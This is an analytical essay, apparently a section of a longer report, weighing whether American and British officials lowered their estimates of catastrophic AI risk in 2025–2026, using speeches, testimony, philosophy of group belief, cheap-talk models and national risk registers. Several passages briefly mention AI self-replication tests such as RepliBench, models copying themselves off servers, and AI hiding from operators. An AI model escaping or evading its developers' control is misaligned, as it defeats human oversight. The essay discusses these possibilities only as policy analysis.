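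The turnover was also Trump's choice. In *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, Goldman (2025) traces his alliance with the technology industry to the support of podcasting venture capitalists, including Sacks. In December 2024, Trump (2024) announced Sacks's appointment in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump Announcing the Appointment* and said Sacks would focus on making America "the clear global leader" in AI and crypto. A president who wants a different policy can appoint people who already favor it, without asking how likely they think a catastrophe is. The turnover therefore explains why the government sounded different, but not why Trump wanted the change.

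### Britain kept its minister and changed the name

Britain's Labour government changed its tone while the same minister, Peter Kyle, was responsible for technology. In July 2024 Labour replaced the Conservatives, who had hosted the Bletchley summit, so the fair comparison is between Labour's first months and February 2025.

In July 2024 the British government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws. In November Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding, and to give the AI Safety Institute, Britain's testing body, more independence from ministers.

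In January 2025 the government published an action plan about AI and economic growth. On 11 February it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, partly on the grounds that the text contained too little about national security. Three days later Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

When Britain renamed the institute, it said the institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias isn't a catastrophic risk, so on paper the change left catastrophic misuse with a larger share of the institute's attention, although a reader who saw only the new name might think Britain had stopped worrying about catastrophe.

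The announcement put less weight on loss of control, but the institute kept working on it. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself without permission, such as renting servers and getting past identity checks. In July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. Kyle had said in February that the institute's work wouldn't change, and he seems to have been right about its work on loss of control.

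No bill for the promised law had appeared by the end of 2025. Yet Kyle kept paying people to test whether models can copy themselves, which he would have had little reason to do if he had come to think the danger negligible. More plausibly, he came to rank growth and good relations with Washington above regulation. But the tests don't show how high he thought the risk was, because they cost little compared with the rest of his department's spending, and the institute's scientists, most of whom stayed on, had a large say in what they tested.

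In June 2025, Lutnick's department dropped "safety" from the name of a testing institute and talked about security. A British minister did the same while testing continued, so the American change in wording is poor evidence that anyone in Washington had lowered their estimate of the risk.

### What "the administration believes" can mean

Headline writers often attribute beliefs to governments, as in "the administration thinks AI doom is overblown". The simplest interpretation is that most of its members think so, which philosophers call the summative view of group belief. Applying it requires deciding who the members are. If they are Trump, Vance, Sacks, Kratsios and Lutnick, at least three of them must hold the belief. Sacks said something close to it in public. Trump had worried aloud about a nuclear war, and Vance's and Kratsios's remarks were about regulation, so only Sacks clearly counts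 toward the three. The answer could be different if the members include the scientists who test models at the Commerce Department, whom nobody has polled.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group can believe something that most of its members don't. In her account, the members jointly commit to believing it as a body. Each then owes it to the others to speak and act accordingly, and they can rebuke anyone who doesn't. One of her examples is a poetry discussion group that settles on an interpretation of a poem. If a member later contradicts it, the others can object that the group had agreed, even if nobody personally finds the interpretation convincing.

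British ministers are bound by a similar rule, the convention of collective responsibility, which requires them to defend the cabinet's decisions in public or resign, whatever they argued in private. A minister who thought in February 2025 that loss of control was the greatest danger would still have had to present the institute as a body concerned with security. The government did hold its new position in Gilbert's sense, but we can infer very little from it about what any one minister expected to happen.

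*Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, starts with a problem that arises when a group votes on its reasons as well as its decisions. Suppose three advisers are asked whether to keep Biden's reporting duty. They agree it is worth keeping only if both a catastrophe is a serious possibility and the duty would make one less likely.

| | Serious possibility? | Would the duty help? | Keep the duty? |
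|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Adviser 2 | yes | no | no |
| Adviser 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each adviser's views are consistent, but the majority views conflict. Two of the three think a catastrophe is a serious possibility, two think the duty would help, and two want to get rid of it. The group would keep the duty if it voted on the reasons and acted on the results, but would repeal it if it voted only on the decision. A spokesman explaining the repeal might then say that the danger isn't serious, although most of the advisers think it is.

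List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule can't fully remove the problem. No rule can treat all members equally, settle every question in the same way using only their views on that question, and still guarantee complete and consistent group judgments whatever the members think. A group has to give up at least one of these conditions, for example by letting its votes on the reasons override its vote on the decision. The group's view of the danger then depends partly on its procedure.

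On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, a decision of the kind in the last column. The reasons he published with it had nothing to do with AI risk, so an outsider can't infer a judgment about danger from the decision. An American president can also avoid inconsistent majorities by deciding alone, but then his advisers don't count equally. If the administration's judgment is simply Trump's, the best evidence of its view before 2025 is his remark about thirteen missiles, together with what he said about China in the same interview.

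Critics of Gilbert, including the philosopher K. Brad Wray, reply that what she describes is acceptance rather than belief, because groups adopt such views to serve their goals. L. Jonathan Cohen drew that distinction for individuals in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In his account, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, which people can't do at will. Accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or say. A defense lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and build her case on it while privately believing he is guilty.

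Michael Bratman, writing in the same year, stressed that what people accept can vary with what they are doing. Someone planning a building may take it for granted that every subcontractor will charge the top of the estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend then offers him a bet on the final bill, he reasons instead from the costs he has expected all along.

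Trump's order of January 2025 can be read as giving officials a premise to work from without requiring them to believe it. The order required a review of Biden-era measures, and a civil servant who had spent 2024 on the reporting duty could carry out that review without changing her view of the danger. She only had to accept, for the review, that a safety rule counts as an obstacle if it slows American companies down.

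An outsider who wants to know what she believes should look at how she acts when the premise doesn't apply. Her memo on the reporting duty would mostly reflect her instructions. If she then moved to a pandemic planning office that let her choose her own assumptions, the outsider would learn much more from whether she planned for an outbreak designed with a chatbot's help.

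## What did officials say in speeches, posts and testimony?

In 2025, senior American officials discussing AI risk mostly talked about the race with China, the harm regulation does, or the motives of the people giving warnings. An official can hold strong views on all of these without thinking a catastrophe unlikely. Two statements are better evidence of what officials believed about the risk itself. In May, Vance said that some dangers from AI worried him, and in August, Sacks argued that predictions of one widely feared route to catastrophe had turned out to be wrong.

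### Five kinds of statement

Suppose an engineer warns that the old dam above a town could burst, and a reporter asks the mayor about it. The mayor might respond in any of five ways.

| What she claims | Her words | Does this report how likely she thinks a flood is? |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is unlikely | "That dam will stand for another century." | Yes |
| Something else matters more | "This year the money has to go to the school." | No |
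| The remedy won't work, or it serves the wrong people | "Sandbags won't hold back a lake." | No |
| Those who warn have bad motives | "That engineer is after a consulting contract." | No |
| Nothing (silence) | She talks about the new gym. | No |

Only the remark about another century is an estimate of the risk. A mayor who gave any of the other responses could privately expect the dam to burst next spring. Those responses are still some evidence of what she believes. People who think a danger is real don't usually dwell on the motives of whoever pointed it out, so a mayor who attacks the engineer is somewhat more likely to trust the dam. She may also be attacking him because she has disliked him for years.

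Real statements are harder to sort than the mayor's. Some are about a different harm. For example, an official who says AI won't cause mass unemployment hasn't said anything about pathogens. Officials also say things they don't believe, so how much even a clear estimate reveals about their beliefs depends on their reasons to be honest.

### Vance in Paris

Vance opened his speech of 11 February 2025 by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he then outlined four main points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. His outline didn't mention catastrophic risk.

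Vance also complained that conferences like this one tend to be "too risk averse". He could have meant that people overestimate the danger, or that they estimate it correctly but give up too much to avoid it. He went straight on to what AI would do for the economy, national security and health care, so he probably meant the second, which is a claim about what matters more.

His firmest prediction was that AI "will never replace human beings". This is an estimate of how likely a harm is, but the harm is job loss, since he was answering industry leaders who talk about replacing workers.

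The best-known line is harder to classify. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Vance as saying that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future, but that building would, from power plants to chip factories. This is a claim about how to win, and someone who believed the risks were real could still make it. The word "hand-wringing" mocks people who worry about safety, but Vance didn't say there that they were wrong.

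Later in the speech, Vance added that concerns about safety don't all go out the window, but that "focus matters" and the focus now had to be on opportunity. Here he almost explicitly ranked opportunity above safety. The Spectator's *Read* introduced its transcript of the speech with the hand-wringing line, and someone who knew only that line would probably think Vance didn't believe in the danger. The later passage makes him sound more like an official who ranks it lower.

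This qualification is only limited evidence of what Vance believed. A speaker who thinks the danger is imaginary might still add one to be polite. "Safety" can also refer to many concerns other than catastrophe. When Vance granted elsewhere in the speech that the internet should be a safe place, his example was a predator preying on a child. He may have meant to keep concerns of that kind and never have worried about catastrophe.

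### Why reassurance from a podium is weak evidence

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that take no money or effort to send, that don't commit the speaker to anything and that the listener can't check. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and the two prefer different decisions.

Suppose an official has seen secret test results and knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100. Legislators don't know, and they consider every value equally likely. They want rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, so a danger of 60 should get a strictness of 60. The official wants rules 10 points looser and would prefer 50. (All of these numbers are invented.)

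If the legislators believed any number he gave them, he would say 50 when the truth was 60. They know this, so they would add 10 to whatever he said. He would then subtract 20, they would add 20, and soon they could learn nothing from a precise number.

A vaguer message can survive. Say the official only ever calls the danger "low" or "high", and the legislators take "low" to mean below some boundary x. After "low" they set the strictness at x/2, the middle of the lower range, and after "high" at (100 + x)/2, the middle of the upper one. For this to be stable, an official who sees a danger of exactly x must not care which word he uses. The strictness he wants, x − 10, must therefore lie halfway between the two levels:

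x − 10 = 25 + x/2

This gives x = 70. The legislators choose 35 after hearing "low" and 85 after hearing "high". An official who sees a danger of 60 wants 50, which is closer to 35, so he says "low". An official who sees a danger of 80 wants 70, which is closer to 85, so he says "high". Neither has a reason to lie, but "low" covers any danger from 0 to 70.

The boundary is 50 plus twice the gap between what the two sides want. If the official wants rules 25 points looser instead of 10, the boundary reaches 100. He then says "low" whatever the tests showed, so the legislators learn nothing from him.

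When an official who wants loose rules says "high", the legislators can narrow the danger to between 70 and 100, but when he says "low", they can only narrow it to between 0 and 70. An admission of danger from someone like Vance should therefore count for more than a reassurance.

In Paris, Vance had an obvious reason to sound reassuring about AI risk. He told the audience that his administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described him as using the trip to project Trump's forceful new style of diplomacy. A vice president who wanted Europe to leave American companies alone could have given much the same speech whether he thought catastrophe quite likely or a fantasy.

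The model assumes that the official knows the truth, which gives politicians too much credit. Vance was three weeks into the job and may not have formed an estimate of the risk that he could conceal.

### Vance in Rome

In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance at the American embassy in Rome, and this time Douthat chose the subjects. Most of the interview was about immigration. When Douthat turned to AI, Vance began with jobs and was as calm as he had been in Paris. He said that cash machines hadn't put bank tellers out of work and that he expected AI to change the economy relatively slowly.

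He then described what did worry him, including teenagers who would rather spend time with a chatbot than with each other. He said that cybersecurity and safe bank accounts could disappear "very soon", and that AI could make communications equipment in space hostile or useless. "So, yeah, I'm worried about this stuff," he said.

Vance was loosely estimating the risk. He said "could" and gave no probability, but he described the danger as coming "very soon", and a large-scale loss of banking and communications would count as the collapse of vital systems. He didn't say whether people or the AI systems themselves would be responsible, so he could have meant misuse or loss of control. But the remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that he considered every catastrophic AI risk negligible.

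He also told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Earlier that month, Douthat had interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). *AI 2027* describes AI companies automating their own research while the United States races China, and in one of its two endings, AI systems kill everyone. Vance mentioned the paper right after saying he was worried, which suggests that it was related to his worry, but he didn't say whether he found it convincing.

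Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He added that he didn't mean the "ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

Vance's answer sounds more like Official B than any other public statement from 2025 does. Official B thought catastrophe fairly likely but opposed the reporting duty because of the race. Vance accepted the scenario for the sake of the question and weighed the response against what China might do. He could easily have said that loss of control was absurd if he thought so, but he didn't. However, discussing a scenario doesn't require believing it will happen, and he never said how likely he thought it was.

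The decisive question for Vance, as for Officials A and B, would have been whether he'd want a pause if China paused too. He came close to raising it when he named China as the obstacle, but then moved on to the moral leadership he hoped Pope Leo would provide.

If he still had a reason to play down the danger when he spoke in Rome, then by the logic of cheap talk his worry there should count for more than his cheerfulness in Paris. But he may not have had one. He had talked to the Pope about AI that day, and he was speaking to a columnist who had just discussed *AI 2027* at length with its author, so sounding concerned may have helped him. Still, he told readers not to worry about jobs, so he wasn't simply telling worried readers what they wanted to hear.

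### Sacks on rapid take-off

In August 2025 Sacks posted an essay on X arguing that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. *David Sacks is correct*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the essay in full and agrees with it. The essay belongs in the top row of the mayor's table because Sacks argued that a particular harm had become less likely and gave reasons.

The harm he had in mind starts with what AI researchers call a rapid take-off, in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each new version is better at making further improvements. The first company to build such a system increases its lead over the others and ends up with a single superintelligence that nobody can match or control.

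Sacks compared this prediction with the models then on the market. The leading ones were getting similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Companies kept overtaking each other with each release, which he said shouldn't be possible if one had achieved a rapid take-off. Models were also specializing, some in coding and others in mathematics, whereas the theory predicted that one model would be best at everything. He also observed that AI systems were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them, supply context and check the results. He used this mainly to argue that predictions of mass job loss were overblown, but it also bears on loss of control.

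The clustering Sacks cited is strong evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but much weaker evidence that none will happen later. Someone who expects a take-off only once AI can do most AI research would also expect close competition until then.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Sacks had started with a 20% chance of a rapid take-off at some point, and that if none were ever coming, he would have been 95% sure of seeing models cluster in 2025. If he had expected a take-off to show itself by then, he might have given clustering only a 10% chance in a world headed for one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then cuts his estimate from 20% to

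(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

But if he had expected the take-off years later, he might have given clustering a 90% chance even with one on the way. Replacing the 0.1 with 0.9 gives about 19%, so his estimate would hardly change. He never said when he expected the take-off, so the same benchmark scores could justify either a sharp drop in his estimate or almost no change.

Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", which leaves his view open to revision by new results. An official who had merely ranked the danger below the race would have less reason to care whether the models were close in performance. Near the end, Sacks repeated that nothing guaranteed the current state of affairs would last, but there he was writing about a few companies coming to dominate the market, which is a different worry from a machine escaping control.

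Sacks's argument also covers only one route to catastrophe. He said the "most likely dystopian outcome" was an alliance of corporate and government power that censors people, and he didn't discuss pathogens. Even if he was right, the developments he welcomed could increase the risk of misuse, such as an engineered pandemic. If five companies offer models of similar ability, an attacker refused by one can try the other four. Sacks also expected open-source models to play a large role, with 80–90% of the capability at a fifth of the cost or less, and developers have far less control over how people use those models after release.

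So the essay is good evidence that Sacks thought a single dominant superintelligence was unlikely, but it doesn't show what he thought about biological weapons. It is better evidence than an unsupported claim because readers can check the benchmark scores, though not whether the scores convinced him. He would have had the same reason to publish the argument if he had only wanted to head off regulation.

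Sacks's later statements were harsher but revealed less about how likely he thought a catastrophe was. In October he accused Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In other words, he claimed that Anthropic, an incumbent, was acting in bad faith to bend regulation to its own advantage. The accusation implies that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, but this suggests only that Sacks thought the risk was lower than Anthropic said. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could accuse a company that puts it at 25% of fear-mongering.

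In November, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". That claim was only about who was behind the warnings, which could be true even if he was right. His August essay is better evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, because it argued from what the models could do.

### Lutnick and Kratsios on institutions

When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. His complaint was about people's motives and harmful rules. But he evidently didn't think every appeal to national security was a pretext. According to the House Science Committee, he told the renamed center, CAISI, to evaluate national security risks from AI such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

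Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" is one of the hardest to classify. It could mean that he considered other risks speculative and therefore unlikely. It could also just describe what a testing center can do, without denying that other risks exist. "Demonstrable" probably meant that a laboratory could test for the harm. It can't have meant that the harm had already happened, because the list included biosecurity and nobody had carried out a mass-casualty attack with an AI-designed pathogen. Loss of control is not among the examples, which fits selective belief, but a few examples after "such as" are weak evidence of what other risks Lutnick had in mind.

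At the UN Security Council, Kratsios rejected centralized control of AI. He later told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that the administration continued "to push back against global AI governance" at the UN, the G7 and elsewhere. His stated reason was to defend American companies from stifling foreign rules (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Someone who feared an AI catastrophe could also oppose global governance as a remedy, so these remarks don't show that he dismissed the risk.

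At the same hearing Kratsios argued for regulating AI by its use, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing AI-powered medical diagnostics and the Federal Aviation Administration overseeing drones. Neither agency would be responsible for a general-purpose model that had copied itself off its developer's servers. His proposal is only weak evidence that he thought such a loss of control unlikely. An official who thought it likely would want someone in charge of it, but Kratsios was explaining why he disliked the European Union's AI law and may have left out other concerns.

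### Kratsios before Congress

A congressional hearing should be better evidence of what an official believes than a speech, because the witness doesn't choose the questions. The witness does choose the opening statement, however, and Kratsios used the same phrase in two of his. In September 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the administration was approaching AI "not with fear, but with responsible boldness" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*), and he repeated those words in the House four months later. The phrase describes an attitude and gives no probability, and because he read it out twice, it is better evidence of the administration's message than of his own beliefs.

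Lawmakers made little use of the Senate hearing to ask about catastrophic risk. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the full committee, used the word "existential" to describe the race with China and what it meant for the American economy. The dangerous uses of AI he wanted to stop were frauds and scams. The first question to Kratsios was about progress in carrying out the AI Action Plan.

The committee's staff prepared five overarching questions for the House hearing of 14 January 2026: which of the plan's recommendations mattered most, what might hinder them, how Congress could support them, what further laws would help, and how Kratsios's office was coordinating the agencies. None of these required a witness to say whether he thought AI might kill a great many people.

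Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the plan for addressing the risks of AI "only minimally". Her examples were sexual images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had made of real people, including children, and chatbots that had encouraged users to kill themselves or others. These harms are serious but not catastrophic in the sense used here, and her questions were about Grok. Democrats also pressed Kratsios on budget cuts and on the administration's attempt to limit state AI laws, Scientific American reported.

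Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, came closer to the subject of catastrophic risk. With his time nearly up, he asked how the government should support work on mitigating AI's risks while still promoting innovation. Kratsios answered that CAISI and its parent institute should develop better ways to measure and evaluate models, so that ordinary people could trust a medical model, for example. Subramanyam then yielded the rest of his time.

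Subramanyam's question let Kratsios choose which risk to discuss, and he chose unreliable products. Subramanyam had asked about the government's role, and Kratsios described one. He was not asked how likely a catastrophe was, so it would be unfair to say he evaded the subject.

Kratsios's view is clearest in his exchange with Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat. She asked about her bill to standardize the documents that describe how an AI model was evaluated, and compared those documents to nutrition labels. Kratsios replied that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models. He said most businesses would use smaller models adapted to a particular job in finance, health or farming, and that government scientists could do the most good by working out how to measure those.

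Kratsios's argument makes sense if evaluation is meant to help as many businesses as possible. Evaluation meant to prevent a catastrophe would start with frontier models, because a model adapted to predict crop yields won't help anyone carry out a virology experiment. Catastrophe therefore doesn't seem to have been his main concern when he thought about evaluation. He may have thought the risk was low, or he may have thought that companies and intelligence agencies already look after frontier models and that a standards institute should stick to standards. "Overemphasis" is a judgment about priorities, and he based it on where people will use AI, not on how dangerous the largest models are.

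Kratsios was vague about many things, so his vague answers about AI risk are not evidence that he was secretly alarmed. When Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairing the hearing, asked whether Congress should write CAISI into law, Kratsios praised CAISI's work on standards but didn't say yes or no. When Haley Stevens of Michigan asked him to commit to a manufacturing program, he said he would love to continue the conversation with Lutnick.

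Members of Congress can also send a witness written questions after a hearing, which would suit this subject better because nobody can avoid them by using up the hearing's time. The official page for the January hearing, House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), lists opening statements and the staff's briefing paper but no written answers. Even a full set of answers would be limited evidence of what a witness believes, because staff usually draft them and other offices review them, so they tend to state the administration's position.

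### Can the law make a witness reveal his estimate?

Lying to Congress carries legal risks that lying in a speech does not. A witness under oath commits perjury by stating something important that he doesn't believe to be true. A separate law covers false statements made in a committee's investigation or review, even without an oath. Either offense can bring five years in prison.

These laws work well for facts. If an official denied having received a test report that showed a model could help someone make a pathogen, an email with the report attached could help prove that he lied. The laws barely work for estimates. Suppose he says, "I consider a loss of control very unlikely," but privately puts the chance at one in ten. He would be lying, but a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt what he really thought, using the same speeches and decisions that leave outsiders guessing.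 "Very unlikely" is also vague enough that he could claim he meant one in ten.

An official can avoid a question about catastrophe without lying, for example by answering with a true remark about medical software. Even under oath, this wouldn't be perjury under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in Bronston v. United States. Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt, was asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account in Geneva. The court threw out his perjury conviction because a literally true answer isn't perjury even if it misleads, and it was up to the lawyer to notice that Bronston hadn't answered the question.

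A lawmaker who wanted to find out what Kratsios believed would do better to ask what he had done about the risk. The lawmaker could ask which test results on biological weapons Kratsios had read and when, whether he had asked anyone for a plan in case a company lost control of a model, and, if so, who was writing it. A false answer could be used against him later, and someone who thought a catastrophe was a real possibility would be more likely to have read such results or asked for such a plan.

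## Did governments' formal risk assessments change?

American and British risk assessments described AI differently from year to year between 2023 and 2026. None of them put a probability on an AI catastrophe, so they can't show that either government's estimate fell. American intelligence agencies said little about AI as a danger in its own right in 2025, then warned in March 2026 that humans must keep control of it. Britain left loss of control over AI out of its main public assessments but kept it in a register run by its science department.

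Formal risk assessments are still the closest thing to an official estimate. Assessors are supposed to rate how likely a harm is separately from how bad it would be and what the government should do about it. This means stating p, the likelihood in the decision rule used for Officials A and B, by itself. Officials don't have to do that when they repeal an order.

### How Britain rates a risk

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the UK government, explains how officials rate each risk. They start with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or within two for malicious acts,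 because those threats change faster. Finally, they score the harm from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the results.

The likelihood score also runs from 1 to 5. Applied to the invented officials, it would look like this:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Example |
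|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | the near-disbeliever (0.01%) |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Official A (0.4%) |
| 3 | 1–5% | Officials B and D (2%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | a future pandemic, in the real 2026 register |
| 5 | above 25% | |

On this scale, A and B would give different scores, although both repealed the reporting duty. D would give the same score as B, because the likelihood score doesn't measure how much an official minds a catastrophe.

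The scale wouldn't register many changes of mind, though. An official whose estimate fell from 4.5% to 1.5% would still give a score of 3. Scores for accidents and attacks aren't directly comparable either, since a steady 5% chance over two years is about 12% over five. It's also unclear which period should apply to loss of control. Like an accident, it can happen without any person intending harm, but an AI system that hides from its operators could change its methods as fast as a terrorist could.

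### Why AI has no score

Britain has never published scores of this kind for AI itself. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life, rather than as an acute risk like a flood or a bombing. The 2023 register used the same category, and its *Foreword* mentioned AI only as a technology bringing opportunities "but also a number of risks".

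In July 2025 the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* assessed 26 chronic risks without giving a probability for any of them, on the grounds that probabilities are less useful for systemic and enduring risks. That makes sense for biodiversity loss, which is already happening, but less sense for an engineered pandemic or an AI model escaping its developer's control, because either would be an event that happens at a particular time.

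The analysis names "outpacing safety measures, misuse, and potential disruptions to society and the economy" as the enduring challenges from AI. It links AI to the acute risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack because someone might use a frontier model to design a bioweapon. The register scores that attack, but an outsider can't tell how much AI contributes to that score. The AI entry doesn't name loss of control. "Outpacing safety measures" could cover it, but the entry lists job losses and an arms race as the long-term uncertainties.

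This looks like a retreat from the Bletchley Declaration, which included "unintended issues of control" among its concerns. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, answering as a Cabinet Office minister, did not promise that it would, but he disclosed that the science department's own AI risk register already included them (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

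The new edition, published that July, added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026). They include interference in British democracy, a cyber attack on the water system and a failure of widely used digital services, but not loss of control.

Jarvis's answer shows that British officials still took loss of control seriously, though someone who had read only the public documents might have concluded otherwise. It doesn't show that their estimate was unchanged, because he could have given the same answer even if the department had cut its likelihood score from 4 to 1.

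British officials have been willing to estimate the likelihood of AI misuse. Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* predicted that generative AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers do things they previously couldn't. That forecast covered about two years and a kind of attack that analysts already knew well. Loss of control is harder to forecast. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Parliament's upper chamber, notes that experts have identified theoretical pathways to it but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain.

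A government can also describe a danger as a scenario without giving its probability. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this, and carries a notice that it isn't a statement of policy. Its five scenarios range from slower progress than expected to a take-off that brings strong growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Officials presumably thought each scenario plausible enough to plan for, but that could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. Publication dates can also mislead. The office developed its previous scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, so a reader could easily mistake a judgment made under the Conservatives for Labour's view.

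### Three American threat assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the American intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment each spring. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three editions.

| Edition | Characteristic wording on AI | Loss of control? | Probability of an AI catastrophe? |
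|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI is "moving into its industrial age" | not in Defense One's summary | none |
| 2025 | China wants to be the "most influential AI power by 2030" | not in Defense One's summary | none |
| 2026 | humans must "maintain control of the machines" | yes, briefly | none |

In 2024, under Biden, the agencies worried about how quickly AI was spreading. ODNI's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) singled out AI and biotechnology as "rapidly advancing". *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) quotes a warning that companies and governments would struggle to shape norms for technologies developing so quickly. The dangers Defense One highlights from the assessment, such as new chemical weapons, fake content and mass surveillance, are all forms of misuse.

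The 2025 edition appeared two months after Trump took office and described AI mostly as something rival countries wanted. The Edge Malaysia's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* (2025) mentions AI only as a field in which Beijing hoped to overtake the United States. This was partly because the layout had changed. The 2024 edition had covered disruptive technologies separately, alongside climate change and health security, but the 2025 edition went through criminals, terrorists and hostile states one by one, which left no natural place for a danger that might come from an American company's model.

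AI regained its own section in the March 2026 assessment, where the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called it "essential" that humans keep control of the machines and of how people use AI. After describing military and intelligence uses, the agencies added that these need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before broad deployment. The second warning may only concern errors such as a drone picking the wrong target.

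Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, used stronger language when she presented the assessment to senators on 18 March. In her written statement, Gabbard (2026) warned of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate" Americans' interests in every area of life. Her warning is recognizably about loss of control, and she gave it before the Mythos model led the White House to consider reviewing new models. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone at the top of the administration regarded the subject as science fiction until Mythos appeared.

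The next day, though, Gabbard told the House Intelligence Committee that her briefing gave the intelligence community's assessments and not her personal views (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). She may have believed what she said about autonomous machines, or she may have only read out a line her staff wrote.

"May threaten" is also vague by the agencies' own standards. Their analysts follow a directive that defines terms for probability as percentage ranges, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 95–99% for "almost certainly." The 2026 assessment often uses these terms, for example in saying that hostile hackers will almost certainly keep attacking American networks, but it uses none of them for the loss of human control.

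Even if it had, the vocabulary wasn't designed for small chances of enormous harm. Its lowest category, "almost no chance", covers 1–5%. An analyst who agreed with Official B that a catastrophe had a 2% chance would have to write that there was almost no chance of one, and a reader would probably think the analyst was dismissing the risk. On the British register, the same estimate would get the middle score of 3.

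### Who decides what goes in

Career analysts do much of the work on these assessments, and the officials who made AI policy in 2025 were free to disagree with them. A published warning makes it harder for those officials to claim that nobody told them, but it doesn't show that Vance or Sacks read it or found it persuasive.

Political appointees can also influence what analysts cover. Gabbard told the senators that the 2026 assessment followed the priorities of Trump's National Security Strategy. The assessment's foreword credits Trump with "sealing the U.S.–Mexico border" and warns against assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. In May 2025, Gabbard had dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy after the council contradicted the administration's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said she was ending the politicization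 of intelligence. Whatever her motive, the dismissals would have given analysts at the council, which coordinates the annual assessment, reason to be careful.

The clearest sign of political editing on AI concerns disinformation. Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI-made propaganda or election interference in the 2026 edition or at the hearing, though both had featured heavily in 2024. In between, the administration had been dismantling programs against disinformation. Britain, a close intelligence partner, added democratic interference to its register four months later. The subject was probably left out of the American report because it had become unwelcome or fell outside the report's purpose, not because analysts had concluded that the threat was gone.

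Climate change disappeared from the 2025 edition in a similar way. When Senator Angus King asked about it, Gabbard replied that the assessment focused on the most direct and critical threats. She was describing the report's scope and didn't claim that climate change had become less dangerous.

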